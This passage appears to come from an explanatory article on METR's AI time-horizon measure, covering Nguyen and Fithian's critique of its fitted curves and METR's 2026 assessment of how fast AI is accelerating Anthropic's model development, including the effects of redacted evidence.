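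Suppose one model succeeds at 50 percent of four-minute tasks and 48 percent of 15-minute tasks, and another succeeds at 52 and 50 percent. Their horizons are four minutes and 15 minutes. The second model's horizon is almost four times as long, but that model is only two percentage points better at either kind of task.

This affects comparisons across years because most models with horizons in the flat range belong to the GPT-4 generation. An increase from four minutes to 15 within that generation may reflect very little change in ability. Later increases of the same proportion, in the range of hours, represent much more improvement. Treating all doublings as equal therefore exaggerates progress among the GPT-4 models compared with progress since.

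Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on tasks they had held back from the fitting. The curves predicted results better than METR's best simple method on all 12 measures, mainly because of the models in the flat range. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The pooled results support the flat range well, but the corrected horizon of any one model is still uncertain.

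They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Because METR's straight line ignores the flat range, its chart is a good record of the models' relative ability. The order and spacing of the points are more trustworthy than the minutes and hours on the axis.

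The link between human time and difficulty is much weaker in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for more than half of the models, the odds of failure rose by less than 28 percent with each doubling of human time (a slope of 0.25). At that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon would still succeed at 32 percent of eight-hour tasks, compared with 14 percent in the earlier example, so its horizon would be a poor guide to which tasks it can do.

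Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos. A person may need an hour to watch a film and answer an easy question about it, so the time partly reflects the film's length. They also cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which used thousands of workers' assessments and found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of jobs.

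METR accepts much of this. In its answers to common questions, it says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do every eight-hour job, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. These trends support the claim that AI is improving quickly in many fields, but they don't make the software horizon a measure of AI in general.

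METR had also tried flexible curves in its March note, before Nguyen and Fithian published their critique, but these predicted no better than a simple curve with the same slope for every model. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate flexible curve to each model, while they fitted one shape to all of them. One model's results on only 228 tasks are too few to show the flat range reliably. Some of the corrected horizons for the GPT-4 generation also fall outside METR's confidence intervals, which qualifies its March conclusion that most reasonable choices stay within them.

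The critique matters for the longer tasks that METR is adding, because their difficulty for AI may flatten again somewhere beyond 30 hours, or rise more steeply, and a straight line fitted to the old tasks would not show either change. An assessor would have to plot the new tasks' difficulty against their human times before treating a doubling from 50 to 100 hours as equal to one from five to ten.

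Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*. He argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for heat. We need such units to describe progress as exponential, or one model as a big leap. The flat range is good evidence for his view. But some uses of the horizon don't need equal units. We can meaningfully say that models went from failing at most one-hour tasks to succeeding at most of them, even if nobody can say how that progress compares with the step before.

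### Twice as fast as before

In November 2026 METR used a period of past progress as its baseline, instead of a single date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

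Its main conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The measure behind this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, not the time horizon. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
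| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 |

The low end of the range, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the speed-up comes from a faulty baseline, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" draws on other evidence as well as the index.

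The choice of baseline period also affects the ratio. Suppose a model's index rises by 20 points in the latest year. If it rose by an average of 10 points a year in the baseline period, the ratio is 2. If the baseline included only the fastest year of that period, when the index rose by 15 points, the ratio would be 1.3. Epoch AI linked an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which appeared partway through METR's baseline period. The baseline therefore includes some fast progress, and a comparison with 2023 alone might have given a larger ratio.

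Several news reports changed METR's comparison. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR compared the latest progress with an average over more than a year and a half. It also found signs that the acceleration had already begun in late 2025, so progress in November 2025 may have been well above that average.

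METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, so the finding does not mean that AI has doubled the speed of research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR is much less certain about the 80 percent figure, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

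Readers can't check most of this assessment because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the removed material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also disclosed that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who trusts METR can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

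The missing data also matter for any repeat of the analysis. To find out in 2028 whether progress has doubled again, another group would need the internal scores from both periods, calculated in the same way. Without Anthropic's cooperation, it could compare only the published ratios. Lorica points out that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

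An earlier disagreement shows what readers of the public documents can miss. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators.

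"About two" would have told the public more about a figure of 1.97 than "not yet two" did, though both are accurate. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.
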